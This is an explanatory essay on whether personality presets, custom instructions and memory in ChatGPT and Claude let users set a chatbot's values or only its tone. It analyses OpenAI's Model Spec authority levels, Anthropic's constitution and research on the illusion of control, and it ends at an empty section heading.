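# Whether customising a chatbot gives users control over its values

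## How a chatbot's values are set and where user settings enter

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude is a product built around a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Users can adapt these products by picking a personality from a menu, writing instructions that apply to every conversation, or allowing the product to remember things from earlier chats. Personalisation means adapting answers to one user, whether the user asked for it or the software inferred it. Customisation is the part that the user sets deliberately.

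A chatbot's values are the priorities it shows when considerations conflict, through what it recommends, refuses, warns against or treats as open to dispute. For example, if a user asks whether to report a brother who cheats on his taxes, the chatbot can favour loyalty, favour honesty or decline to take a side, and none of these is neutral. Customisation might let users set these priorities, or it might only let them change how the chatbot speaks while the company's priorities stay the same. Several parties write the material that shapes an answer, at different stages, so telling which is the case first requires knowing who writes what and when.

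### What shapes an answer, and who writes it

A language model's core is its weights, a vast set of numbers that determine what text it produces from any input. Pre-training sets them first. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) describes a model learning to predict the next word across a dataset containing parts of the Internet. Given "instead of turning left, she turned", it gets better at supplying "right". After billions of sentences, it has picked up grammar, many facts, some ability to reason, and some of the biases in the text. What it learns at this stage comes from everyone whose text the company collected, and hardly any of them were trying to give a chatbot values.

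The company then changes the weights again in post-training, this time with specific aims. In OpenAI's 2023 account, human reviewers rated possible answers under OpenAI's guidelines, and the model generalised from those ratings to requests no reviewer had seen. Some guidelines were narrow, such as not completing requests for illegal content, while others were as broad as avoiding positions on controversial topics. The rule about controversial topics involves a value judgement, since somebody has to decide which topics count as controversial.

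Much post-training also uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers, a scoring system rates them, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. Companies also train personality this way. Nathan Lambert's course on post-training includes a lecture on the subject, *An Introduction to Character Training*.

Company staff also write long documents on how a model should behave. OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Such a document affects the model's weights only through training, where the company uses it to decide which answers to reward. The company also uses it to set out the bounds, which are the limits on behaviour that no user setting can change.

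After training, the model's weights stay the same until the company trains it again, and everything else reaches the model as text. When a user sends a message, the product puts it into a longer document and gives that to the model. The system prompt usually comes first. It contains instructions from the company, or from a business building on the company's model, and the user does not normally see it. By editing this text, the company can change a default, which is what the model does when nobody has told it otherwise, for every user. In January 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company made GPT-5.2 Instant, one of ChatGPT's models, more conversational through what it called a "Personality System Prompt Update".

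Custom instructions go into the same document. The user writes them once, and the product supplies them to the model in every later conversation. Memory adds facts about the user that the product has stored or inferred. These facts come from the user's chats, but software selects and words them. The conversation itself comes last, ending with the user's latest message.

Everything a user contributes is text, added after the company has set the model's weights. This text can change an answer a great deal, but deleting it leaves the model exactly as it was.

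User text can also affect the weights indirectly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* explains that the company uses information from people's instructions to improve its models, for example by teaching them to adapt to instructions "without overdoing it", and that users can opt out. OpenAI may also train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts where a data setting allows it. But OpenAI decides what the model should learn from this data, and the changes go into a model that everybody uses. Writing "stop lecturing me" may add one example to a future training run, but it doesn't let the user set the model's values.

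Choosing a model is probably the deepest change a ChatGPT user can make from a menu, because it changes which weights produce the answer. But OpenAI decides which models are on the menu and for how long. Lambert recounts that when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, the backlash was so intense that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within about 24 hours. OpenAI then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The company says it keeps a model available for about 90 days after its successor appears.

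### The promise of 2023

OpenAI once described user settings in much bolder terms. By February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's launch, users were circulating answers they found politically biased or offensive. OpenAI responded with a plan to improve the model's default behaviour, seek public input on defaults and hard bounds, and let users "Define your AI's values, within broad bounds".

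OpenAI wrote that AI should be "customizable by each user up to limits defined by society". It accepted that this would mean allowing outputs that other people, including OpenAI itself, might strongly disagree with. It said some limits would always remain, because unlimited customisation would risk misuse and mindless agreement with the user. But it added that setting all the limits itself would violate its charter's commitment to avoid concentrating power.

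This is a promise about values on any fair reading, since a company does not strongly disagree with a font size or a cheerful greeting. But while the heading offers users a choice over their AI's *values*, the product announced below it is an upgrade that lets them "easily customize its behavior". Behaviour is a much broader term, which also covers changes such as no longer using emoji.

Custom instructions came first, in July 2023, as a beta for subscribers to ChatGPT's paid Plus plan. Users type them into a free-text box, whose design does not limit them to matters of style. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Custom instructions for ChatGPT*, described moderation software meant to keep instructions that broke the company's usage policies from being saved, and said the model could refuse or ignore instructions that led to answers breaking those policies.

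This box comes closer to what OpenAI promised than anything else it has shipped since, though the company does not present it that way. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) suggests filling it with one's job, preferred tone and output formats, and "guardrails" such as a request to ask clarifying questions, and likens the result to a default "working style". A user could also type that animal suffering should count as heavily as human suffering, and the box will accept this text. Only tests of the model can show whether it then gives advice accordingly and keeps doing so over many conversations.

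In July 2026 OpenAI raised the limit on ChatGPT's custom instructions from 1,500 characters to 5,000 for paying and institutional users, except those on the cheaper Go plan, who still get 1,500, as do Free users. In September 2026 it announced a plan to retire custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users build with their own saved instructions. Plugins, which can combine reusable instructions with connected apps, will replace them.

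### Presets and characteristics

Most people will not write even 50 characters of instructions, so OpenAI built presets, which are personalities that the company writes and the user picks from a menu. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* lists Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd among an early set. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it changed the menu to default, professional, friendly, candid, quirky, efficient, cynical and nerdy.

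Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, wrote in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that one default could not suit ChatGPT's more than 800 million users. Simo said the model would have the same capabilities under every preset, and only the style of its answers would differ, such as how formal, playful or direct they were and how much jargon they used. Simo conceded that eight personalities do not cover human diversity, but said OpenAI's research showed that many people prefer simple, guided control to open-ended options. For "power users", the same release made ChatGPT follow custom instructions more reliably over long conversations. Simo gave the example of users who had told ChatGPT not to use em dashes and still got them.

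That account does not cover what the model recommends or refuses. The description of the product no longer included the word "values", which had been prominent in 2023.

In December 2025 OpenAI added finer controls, which it calls Characteristics. Users can turn warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji up or down. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) notes that they can also leave each at its default. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* specifies that turning warmth down should keep "the same response length and completeness" in a more neutral tone. In its example about preparing for a job interview, the warm and cool versions both tell the user to practise and to have a few stories or examples ready, but only the cool one mentions researching the company.

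By autumn 2026, ChatGPT offered six preset personalities in addition to the default. On its help page, OpenAI describes the limits of these presets more firmly than Simo did, telling users that changing the personality does not change what ChatGPT can or cannot do, "or the safety rules it ...". The preset also doesn't affect everything the model writes. For example, someone who has selected Friendly and asks for code to calculate shipping costs gets ordinary code.

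The sample answers on that page are more informative than the descriptions. One imagined user writes that somebody read their message an hour ago, and asks whether they are overthinking it. Efficient replies that the user is "assuming intent from silence". Cynical compares the user's worries to a season of plot twists. Friendly is gentler, and Candid recommends treating silence as unknown rather than negative. They all conclude that an hour means very little, so a user choosing among these personalities is choosing how the advice is delivered.

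OpenAI chose these samples, and the question is an easy one, so they show what the company intends rather than what the model does under pressure. Even as intended, the styles overlap a little with values. OpenAI describes Candid as giving clear callouts of risks and gaps, and Friendly as helping users reach their own decisions. A model's values, in the sense given above, include what it warns about and how far it leaves a decision to the user.

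The Nerdy setting, which OpenAI dropped in March 2026, moving its users to the default, blurred style and values more plainly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) includes part of the system prompt for Nerdy. In it, OpenAI told the model to be passionately enthusiastic about promoting truth, the scientific method and critical thinking, and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Promoting truth is clearly a value, and users who selected Nerdy got it along with the playful style, in words OpenAI had written.

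That essay also shows that a preset can involve training as well as a prompt. OpenAI had noticed its models mentioning goblins and gremlins unusually often. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Its prompt explained some of this, but OpenAI had also trained its models in the personality with a reward signal meant to encourage Nerdy answers. When OpenAI's researchers compared answers to the same task with and without the creatures, the signal tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

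OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI explains this as a loop in which training rewards playful answers that happen to contain a goblin, the model produces more of them, and some become training examples for later rounds. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy preset.

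The evidence concerns a harmless verbal tic about goblins, not a moral priority, but it shows how a preset can affect people who never chose it. Although a user who selects a preset doesn't change the model's weights, a company does when it trains its models to play that preset, and what they learn can appear in their answers to other users.

### Memory

Memory is the part of personalisation that has changed most and that users write least of themselves. OpenAI introduced it in February 2024. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, memories at launch were separate from the conversations that produced them, so deleting a chat left the memory in place. In October 2025, ChatGPT began ranking saved memories automatically, based on how recent a detail was and how often the user talked about the topic.

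Two larger changes followed in 2026. In May, OpenAI introduced a new default model, GPT-5.5 Instant. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* reported that the model would draw on past chats, uploaded files and, if connected, the user's Gmail, starting with paying subscribers on the web. In June, the company began replacing the list of remembered items with a summary that the software writes and updates. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reported that entries are sorted under headings such as work, hobbies, travel and education, and that users can correct them or mark them "Don't mention this again".

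Users have partial control over ChatGPT's memory. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, they can edit the memory summary, delete remembered items, switch memory off, or open a temporary chat that ignores it. A "Sources" button under an answer shows some of the personal material behind it. But the summary does not include everything that memory can draw on, and Sources may leave out some of what shaped a response. Even with memory off, certain limited safety uses of a person's context continue in rare, high-risk situations.

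OpenAI distinguishes custom instructions, which are direct guidance from the user, from memory, which develops across conversations. The difference matters for values because custom instructions let users say how a fact about them should be used, as in "I keep kosher, so plan meals accordingly." If a user only mentions a synagogue in passing, the software may or may not let that affect a later answer about marriage. OpenAI also warns that a preference for serious replies stored in memory may override the traits of a personality the user deliberately picked.

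A provider can even change the limits on a chatbot's behaviour based on what it infers about a user, which is personalisation but not customisation. Since January 2026 OpenAI has used a model to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18, from signals such as the account's age, the times of day it is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age. OpenAI applies extra safeguards to accounts the model classifies as belonging to minors, and misclassified adults can have them removed by submitting a selfie to a verification service.

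### Claude's settings, and a setting nobody labels

Anthropic divides Claude's settings in a similar way. Its *Understanding Claude's personalization features* describes account-wide instructions for a person's general preferences, project instructions for one body of work, and styles for how Claude formats and delivers its answers. Project instructions can "define roles or perspectives" for Claude to adopt, and "perspectives" is about the closest term to values on either company's help pages. Anthropic is phasing out styles as a separate feature. According to its *Styles are moving to skills*, users' own styles will become skills, which start switched off, and three of the company's ready-made styles will disappear. Shannon Glennon of Syracuse University noted in *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It* that memory, a running summary drawn from past chats, reached all Claude users in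 March 2026.

| | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Claude (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made manner | Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Cynical | Learning, kept as a skill; Concise, Explanatory and Formal removed in the move to skills |
| Adjustable manner | Warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, emoji | Users' own styles, becoming skills |
| Standing instructions | Free text, up to 1,500 or 5,000 characters depending on plan | Free text, account-wide |
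| Instructions for one project | Yes | Yes |
| Memory | Summary written by the software; past chats, files and connected apps, depending on plan and region | Running summary written by the software |
| Setting labelled as moral or political values | None found | None found |

The last row is based on the two companies' help pages about personalisation. Anthropic's *Personalization and settings* lists five articles. One covers the features just described, and the others cover appearance, language, the choice of model and effort, and break reminders with quiet hours. OpenAI's pages cover personality, characteristics, instructions and memory. *Set custom instructions*, from the French developer Mistral, describes similar settings, with a choice of tone and a box for the user's role, field and preferred output.

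Neither company's list therefore includes a control for making Claude or ChatGPT rank honesty above kindness, or liberty above equality. In both products, users can instead write a moral principle in the instructions box, which they also use for style requests such as shorter paragraphs.

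## What would count as control over a model's values

In May 2026 OpenAI told ChatGPT users, "You remain in control of what's in your memory", according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's new default model is more factual and better at personalization*. That assurance concerns stored facts, and a user could choose every fact in ChatGPT's memory but still have no say over what the model does with them. The user might also have no say over how the model applies a moral principle typed into the instructions box.

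### Choosing, influencing and controlling

Choosing means picking from options that somebody else has set out. A hotel guest chooses a room from those free that night. Influencing means shifting an outcome somewhat, while other forces also shape it. A guest who complains to reception about the cold may influence the heating. Controlling means deciding the outcome, even when something pushes the other way. A guest controls the room's temperature if they have a thermostat that holds it at 21 degrees through a frost.

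The definition of control should include resistance because people often get what they want without controlling anything. Suppose a user thinks honesty matters more than kindness, and the model already favours honesty. Its answers will suit this user with or without any setting. Testing whether a setting gives control therefore requires users who want something the model would not otherwise do.

Control can have limits and still be control. A guest whose thermostat runs only from 17 to 24 degrees still decides the temperature within that range. Arnstein (1969) wrote in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* that nobody has "absolute control", not even the President of the United States. So limits on ChatGPT do not show that users lack control. Whether users have control depends on how much of moral interest they can decide within those limits.

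Some choices give users very little control. Many chatbots have a "regenerate" button, which produces another answer to the same question. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), a study of AI advice for autistic users, notes that these buttons show that answers vary but don't let users ask for more comforting advice, or for advice that encourages them to try new things. It suggests a slider between the two, which designers would train and users would set. That would let users adjust a value, though the designers would still have chosen the slider's two ends.

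### Who decides what is on the menu

One way to study power is to see who gets their way in open disagreements. In the early 1960s the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that this misses a "second face of power", which people exercise by keeping issues from coming up for decision. A factory owner who keeps pollution off the council's agenda, for example, never has to win a vote on it.

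ChatGPT users get the personality they pick from the menu, such as Cynical. But the menu has no option for how heavily to weigh a patient's wishes against the family's, so users can't choose that there. A free-text box partly solves this by letting users raise matters that the company left off the menu.

*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objected that Bachrach and Baratz had conflated issues that somebody covertly keeps off the agenda with issues that stay off it because of a general bias in how institutions work. The objection is fair for chatbots too. OpenAI may have avoided moral settings on purpose, or its designers may think of personality as a matter of tone, and the settings menu would look the same either way. The difference matters for judging OpenAI's motives, but it matters little to a user who wants a moral setting.

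In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein, a former adviser to the US government on its Model Cities programme, sorts the ways officials invite people to take part into eight rungs, according to how much power citizens have over the result. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials try to win people over or "cure" them. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people can hear, be heard and give advice, but officials keep the right to decide. Only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, let people bargain over decisions or make them.

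Custom instructions do not fit neatly on this ladder. OpenAI keeps the final say over which instructions its models should follow, much as officials do under placation. Yet a user who asks for metric units needs nobody's approval. This user is also deciding only about their own chats, whereas Arnstein's citizens wanted a share in decisions about a whole neighbourhood. The same user has about as much say over the model everybody uses as someone who has filled in a survey.

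Arnstein had a low opinion of surveys. They had repeatedly found that poor mothers most wanted "tot-lots", small playgrounds for young children, but most of the women had answered without knowing what else they could ask for. Arnstein argued that the mothers might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. OpenAI's finding that many people prefer simple, guided control is weak evidence against moral settings for the same reason, if nobody offered those people such a setting.

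Some users want more control than a menu of options gives them. In the survey reported in *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), 78.9% of participants wanted some kind of influence over system prompts. Some of them found unrestricted control too much, and one did not want "to act as a developer for the AI". Wanting influence over a system prompt doesn't necessarily mean wanting to set a model's morals, but it suggests that users care about more than tone.

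### Why feeling in control is not enough

It is risky to rely on users' own reports of whether a setting gives them control. In *The illusion of control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues described an interview study and an online study of a Twitter feed with a slider for the popularity of posts. In one version, the slider secretly randomised the feed. Viewers were more satisfied when the feed had controls, whether or not the controls worked. The fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale compared with having no slider. When the feed did not behave as expected, users often blamed themselves, even if the slider was working at random.

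A later study found a smaller effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, repeated the test with 762 American adults, who each browsed a feed for 60 seconds. The working slider sorted posts into seven bands by number of likes, while the fake one shuffled the posts and split them into seven groups. Providing a slider raised satisfaction by an estimated 0.13 points on the seven-point scale.

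Hsu and colleagues offer a good explanation for the gap. The 2018 feed showed ten posts at a time, so people who never touched the slider saw only those ten. Moving even a random slider brought up new posts, which was a real benefit rather than a placebo effect. In the later experiment, everyone could scroll to see more posts.

*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports a broader set of 17 experiments, with 10,825 participants, which also suggests that people are harder to fool than the 2018 result implied. Having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they preferred unless it really did make that outcome more likely.

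Even so, feeling in control is a poor test of whether a setting works. In the 2025 experiment, using the fake slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, about as much as using the working one did. A chatbot's settings are harder to check than a slider because the user never sees the answer the model would have given with different settings. Social media users have a similar difficulty with TikTok's "Not Interested" button, which doesn't always work as advertised, according to research described by Northeastern (2026).

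### Five questions to ask of a setting

A better test looks at what the model does and who can change it. Five questions cover most of what matters:

1. Does the setting change what the model recommends or refuses, or only the wording? Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, distinguish a model that adapts to a user's ideology or values from one that adapts to preferences about length, formality or technical language. To tell which has happened, one can ignore the tone of two answers and compare what they advise.
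2. Does the effect last? A model that has adopted a principle should still apply it late in a long conversation, after the user has stopped repeating it, and again in a new conversation next month.
3. Who wins in a conflict? OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a formal ranking, in which every instruction has an authority level and the model should give priority to the higher one. A user can also lose less formally, if the model drifts back to its baseline leaning, the value it favours when nobody steers it.
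4. Who wrote the options, and who can withdraw them? People who had chosen ChatGPT's Nerdy personality lost it when OpenAI retired it.
5. Can the user see and undo the effect? Seeing is not enough by itself. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) points out that making an AI's behaviour intelligible is different from letting users shape what it does next.

These criteria do not count equally. A setting that alters only the wording gives no control over values, however long it lasts and however easily the user can undo it. If it alters the advice, the user has control when the setting prevails in conflicts, and only influence when it doesn't. Who owns the options affects how far the user can rely on them. A tenant may control the heating in a flat even though the landlord could take out the boiler, but the tenant can't count on keeping that control.

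### A worked example

Suppose a woman's father is dying of cancer. He has asked about an assisted death, which is legal where they live, and she wants help thinking about his care and how to answer him. She is Catholic and wants advice based on Catholic teaching, which forbids assisted dying but lets patients refuse treatment whose burdens outweigh its benefits. A secular adviser might instead treat her father's wishes as decisive.

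She could pick Candid from ChatGPT's menu of personalities. OpenAI describes it as direct and encouraging, with honest feedback and clear next steps. She can expect a blunter answer, perhaps with more about the risks of each course, but the description doesn't address whether an assisted death is wrong. The setting should last because it applies to all her chats, including existing ones, though instructions she gives during a conversation can obscure its effect. Candid cannot prevail in a conflict over assisted dying because it includes no position on the subject. OpenAI wrote Candid and can withdraw it. She can see the change in tone at a glance and undo it in seconds.

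Or she could write a custom instruction: "When I ask about my father's care, reason from Catholic teaching, and tell me where that teaching leaves the decision to us." If this works, the advice itself changes. Mentions of Catholicism would be weak evidence of that change, since a model could quote a papal encyclical and still give the same advice it would have given without the instruction. It would be stronger evidence if the model stopped treating an assisted death as an option and started discussing which treatments her father could rightly refuse.

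Control would also have to last. Her text will reach the model every time, and Infobae's *Ahorra tiempo en ChatGPT* (2026) says this includes conversations that were already open. But the model may not give the text the same weight after forty messages about hospice beds and morphine.

The same article overstates the case when it says that ChatGPT carries out exactly what the user has written. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, reports that OpenAI, in the new version of its Model Spec, asks models to understand an instruction's purpose before applying it. This should usually help, but a model might infer that a grieving daughter mainly wants comfort and soften the teaching she asked for. If the model leans towards respecting a patient's wishes, her instruction would also have to keep its effect after she described her father's pain and his request.

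She wrote the instruction herself, which is a large advantage over Candid. But it is only one sentence, so the model has to fill in the Catholic teaching. Catholics disagree about hard cases, and what the model presents as the Church's view depends on the texts it learned from and how OpenAI trained it. OpenAI also decides how long her instruction can be and whether to offer a box for it at all.

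A user can read, edit or delete an instruction she wrote, but she can't see how much it affected a particular answer. She could delete it and ask again, but a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so she would need to compare several answers with the instruction and several without.

Candid therefore lets her choose how the advice is delivered. The written instruction could give her influence over what the advice says, and it would give her control if the model followed it even when it would lean another way by default.

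### The sceptical argument and the strongest reply

A sceptic thinks that customisation almost never gets that far. Reconstructed in premises, the argument runs:

1. Company rules cap what users may change.
2. Within the cap, menu settings mostly alter tone.
3. When users ask for a change of substance within the cap, the model's trained leanings usually win.
4. The adaptation that remains is either guesswork about what type of person the user is, or mere agreement with the user.
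5. So customisation offers a choice of manner inside a moral framework that the company has fixed.

There is some evidence for each premise. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates root-level rules from defaults that users can override. OpenAI tells users that its Characteristics "adjust the vibe". In the *Model vs. User* (2026) experiments, the side that matched the model's baseline leaning won most conflicts, and early success in steering a model (changing its behaviour without retraining it) often faded. Kirk and colleagues list profiling and reinforcing users' biases among the risks of personalised models.

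The sceptic's case against the Catholic daughter's instruction, however, rests mainly on the premise that trained leanings usually win, which allows for exceptions. A cap on what users may change can still leave them a great deal of control. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* even says that users and developers can "fully customize model behavior" within the boundaries set by its platform-level rules. If that were accurate, the cap would be no great obstacle to her. The premise about menus does not affect her either, because she used the text box.

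That claim is also in tension with the charge of mere agreement, because a model that follows its trained leanings against the user is not merely agreeing. A sceptic can hold both views, but only by saying where each applies. Perhaps models defer to users on opinions but not on advice. For example, a model might warmly endorse the daughter's faith and then recommend what it would have recommended to anyone. That position is coherent, but it needs evidence about both kinds of behaviour.

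The strongest reply is that plain written instructions can change the substance of what a model says. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) tested 32 values on 500 prompts, using written cues for how strongly a model should value or reject each one. Many values shifted substantially in both directions, though the amount varied by value and model. Where a model already strongly endorsed a value, such as security, the shifts were mostly downwards because there was little room to go up.

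If ordinary users can get similar results, the sceptic has to drop the claim that customisation lets users choose only a model's manner. The sceptic could still make the weaker claim that users influence a model's values while the company controls them. Changing a model's answers on a set of prompts does not refute this, because the model might still return to its baseline leaning in a long conversation that pulls it there.

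## What company rules allow a user to change

Experiments can show that a written instruction shifts a model's answers, but not whether the company wants that shift. A shift the company regards as a fault may disappear in the next round of training. OpenAI describes its intentions in the Model Spec, which it first published in May 2024 and has revised several times since.

### Five levels of authority

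The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions at five levels of authority and assigns one of these levels to each of its sections.

| Level | Who can change it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody during a conversation, including OpenAI | No instructions for making weapons; no hateful content about protected groups |
| System | OpenAI, through system messages | No erotica or extreme gore outside contexts such as art or science |
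| Developer | A business building on the model | No definitive legal, medical or financial advice |
| User | The user, by explicit instruction | Objectivity, honesty, no flattery, no gratuitous abuse |
| Guideline | The user, by instruction or through context | Warmth, a professional tone, pointing out when a request conflicts with the user's long-term goals |

The model should first gather every instruction that might apply. It should then drop any that conflict with the wording or purpose of a higher-level one, any that a later message at the same level has replaced, and any that look like mistakes, and follow the rest. OpenAI writes that, beyond the root rules, the document "explicitly delegates all remaining power" to the system, the developer and the end user. OpenAI, which writes the system messages, comes first on that list, and the user comes last.

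OpenAI tells models not to let a user's message affect how they interpret higher-level rules, even if the user claims that thousands of people will die otherwise. In one of its examples, a user asks why the model won't write erotica for them and their wife. The model may explain the policy and offer to help with the plot, but it shouldn't make an exception on the grounds that a shared story might bring the couple closer.

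OpenAI has also slightly limited its own ability to override its rules. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), in September 2025 the company renamed the top level of authority from Platform to Root and placed it above system messages, which had previously had equal authority. OpenAI therefore can't waive a root rule by adding a line to the system prompt, though it can still rewrite the Model Spec. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the February 2025 version a "deontological chain of command", meaning a ranking built on rules that hold whatever the consequences. He objected that whoever is at the top can change the rules below.

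### What context can change and what needs an instruction

A model can set a guideline aside because of context alone. In an example OpenAI (2025) was using by February of that year, a user asks the model to speak like a realistic pirate. The user hasn't mentioned swearing, but realistic pirates swear, so the guideline against it no longer applies. The user's history can also count as context.

Changing a user-level default requires an explicit instruction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity exist so that people can trust the model, and that they shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes". If users have to ask for a change, they at least know about it.

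This should give custom instructions more power than memory. If ChatGPT has stored that a user canvasses for a left-wing party, it could reasonably skip the basics when she asks about elections. But it shouldn't give her a left-wing answer about taxes unless she asks for one, for example by writing "answer political questions as a socialist would" in her custom instructions.

Some user-level defaults are moral priorities. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user who has cheated on their girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. By default, the model shouldn't say it is sure she will, because OpenAI rules out even white lies. But honesty is a user-level default, and OpenAI says explicit instructions can override it, so a user who wants comforting answers may ask for them.

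Only a developer, not a user, can lift the rule against giving definitive medical, legal or financial advice. A user who asks whether to buy a company's shares should get help thinking it through and perhaps a suggestion to see a licensed adviser, even if they have written that they are an adult and accept responsibility for any losses.

Under this ranking, the Catholic daughter's instruction can change how the model discusses euthanasia. OpenAI gives whether euthanasia should be legal as an example of a moral question on which models should generally describe the range of views without taking a stance. That default is at the user level, so she can replace it by asking for reasoning from Catholic teaching. She can't remove the caution about medical advice, and the model may still refer her to her father's doctors about his morphine.

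### The commitment on customisation

A commitment near the top of the same document seems to take much of this away. OpenAI writes that in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, customisation, personalisation and localisation "should never override any principles above the 'guideline' level", except where localisation is needed to comply with the law. Objectivity is one level above guideline. Read literally, the commitment means ChatGPT users can customise the model's warmth but not its neutrality, which is very close to the sceptic's conclusion.

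But further down, OpenAI explains that objectivity has user-level authority so that users and developers can customise the model "to match preferred viewpoints". If "customisation" means the same thing in both places, the two statements contradict each other.

The commitment is most likely meant to restrain companies, especially OpenAI. It follows a promise to be open about changes that OpenAI makes through system messages or because of local laws, and localisation is done by companies, not users. In its commentary on objectivity, OpenAI warns about "third-party customization" that would bias ChatGPT's answers, not about users who ask for a slant. In March 2026 OpenAI said its red-line principles include a promise never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products like ChatGPT.

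The best evidence for this reading is an example in OpenAI's text in which a frustrated user tells the model to stop presenting both sides. The model should agree to frame things from the user's perspective for the rest of the conversation and add that the user can ask for the same in future ones. A lasting change of viewpoint at the user's request is customisation by any normal definition.

Still, the commitment is badly worded. ChatGPT's settings have a "Personalization" menu where users choose a style and tone, so readers could naturally think the commitment applies to that menu. The October 2025 text also doesn't specify which level of authority ChatGPT's saved custom instructions have. OpenAI treats them as a product feature and describes the Model Spec as covering only the model.

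A company can build a product in which saved preferences affect only style. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop passes a customer's saved preferences to the model and tells it to ignore anything that would affect the substance of its behaviour. The customer has asked for a thank-you line at the end of each answer and for any shipping discount they want, but gets only the thank-you line. That is sensible for a shop, but if ChatGPT used the same design, the daughter would get the default advice in a Catholic tone of voice.

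OpenAI has since updated the Model Spec. OpenAI's summary of the August 18, 2026 changes lists none to the authority levels or to this commitment. It mentions changes on relationships between chatbots and teenagers and on questions that rest on false premises, and a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes an earlier update that added principles for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI counts these principles among its hard rules, so how much a user may change now depends partly on age.

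### Three requests

The three requests below assume that ChatGPT treats text in the instructions box as an explicit instruction from the user.

Users can usually get a sarcastic tone easily. OpenAI treats warmth and professionalism as guidelines, and a user's own joking manner might be enough to change them. Abusive sarcasm takes a request, because the rule against gratuitous abuse is a user-level default. If a user complains that a colleague types slowly, the model shouldn't mock the colleague unprompted. But if a short, balding computer science professor asks for a roast, OpenAI wants the model to provide one, and its sample answer says that the professor's hairline is receding faster than a calculus student's will to live. Jokes that demean people for their race or religion are forbidden at the root level, which users can't override.

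**A partisan viewpoint.** Under OpenAI's rules, a model asked whether it believes in affirmative action should by default either outline both cases or decline to give an opinion. In OpenAI's example of an override, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of the policy, and the model says that affirmative action tries to end racial discrimination by discriminating. OpenAI treats messages from users and developers alike unless they conflict, so a user should be able to get the same answer. The instruction changes the substance of what the model says, so it's hard to call it a choice of manner.

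A user can choose which side the model argues for, but can't have the argument tailored to them. For example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says he is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind. The model can give him information relevant to his interests and general arguments for Candidate Y, but it can't tailor the persuasion to him, even at his request. OpenAI forbids this because anyone could otherwise get around the rule by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate.

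If a user asks for help copying a doctor's signature so that an insurer will approve a claim faster, the model should decline and offer to help with an appeal. The ban on assisting illicit behaviour is a root rule, so nothing the user writes in the instructions box can change it, even if they sincerely believe the insurer is behaving worse than they are. Stated intentions matter a good deal at this level. A model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre for someone who simply asks, but refuse if the person says they want to buy enough explosives to fill it.

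The sceptic was right that OpenAI limits what users may change, but only the forgery exceeds those limits. They allow a change of political or religious viewpoint, so if users don't get one, the cause must be the product's design or the model's behaviour.

### Anthropic's constitution

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude also separates what is fixed from what is adjustable. The fixed part includes a short list of hard constraints, such as never helping to create biological weapons. Operators, Anthropic's name for businesses that build on Claude, can adjust Claude's defaults within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust them further within the operator's limits. Users may ask for crude language or harsh feedback. They may also ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, provided there are no signs of risk. That last change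 goes a little beyond manner, since it affects what Claude recommends.

The companies differ more in how they handle behaviour that falls between the hard constraints and the defaults. OpenAI mostly uses ranked rules, while Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgement and aims to train a model with good character that can weigh harms and benefits in each case. Anthropic describes adjustments by operators and users as context that changes which action is best, without changing the standards Claude uses to judge actions. Anthropic also makes even-handedness on contested political questions a default. But a user who asks Claude for partisan answers is giving it a reason to provide them, whereas under OpenAI's rules the same user would be giving an instruction that outranks the default. Claude may well comply, but the user's request is less decisive.

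### The dispute over neutrality

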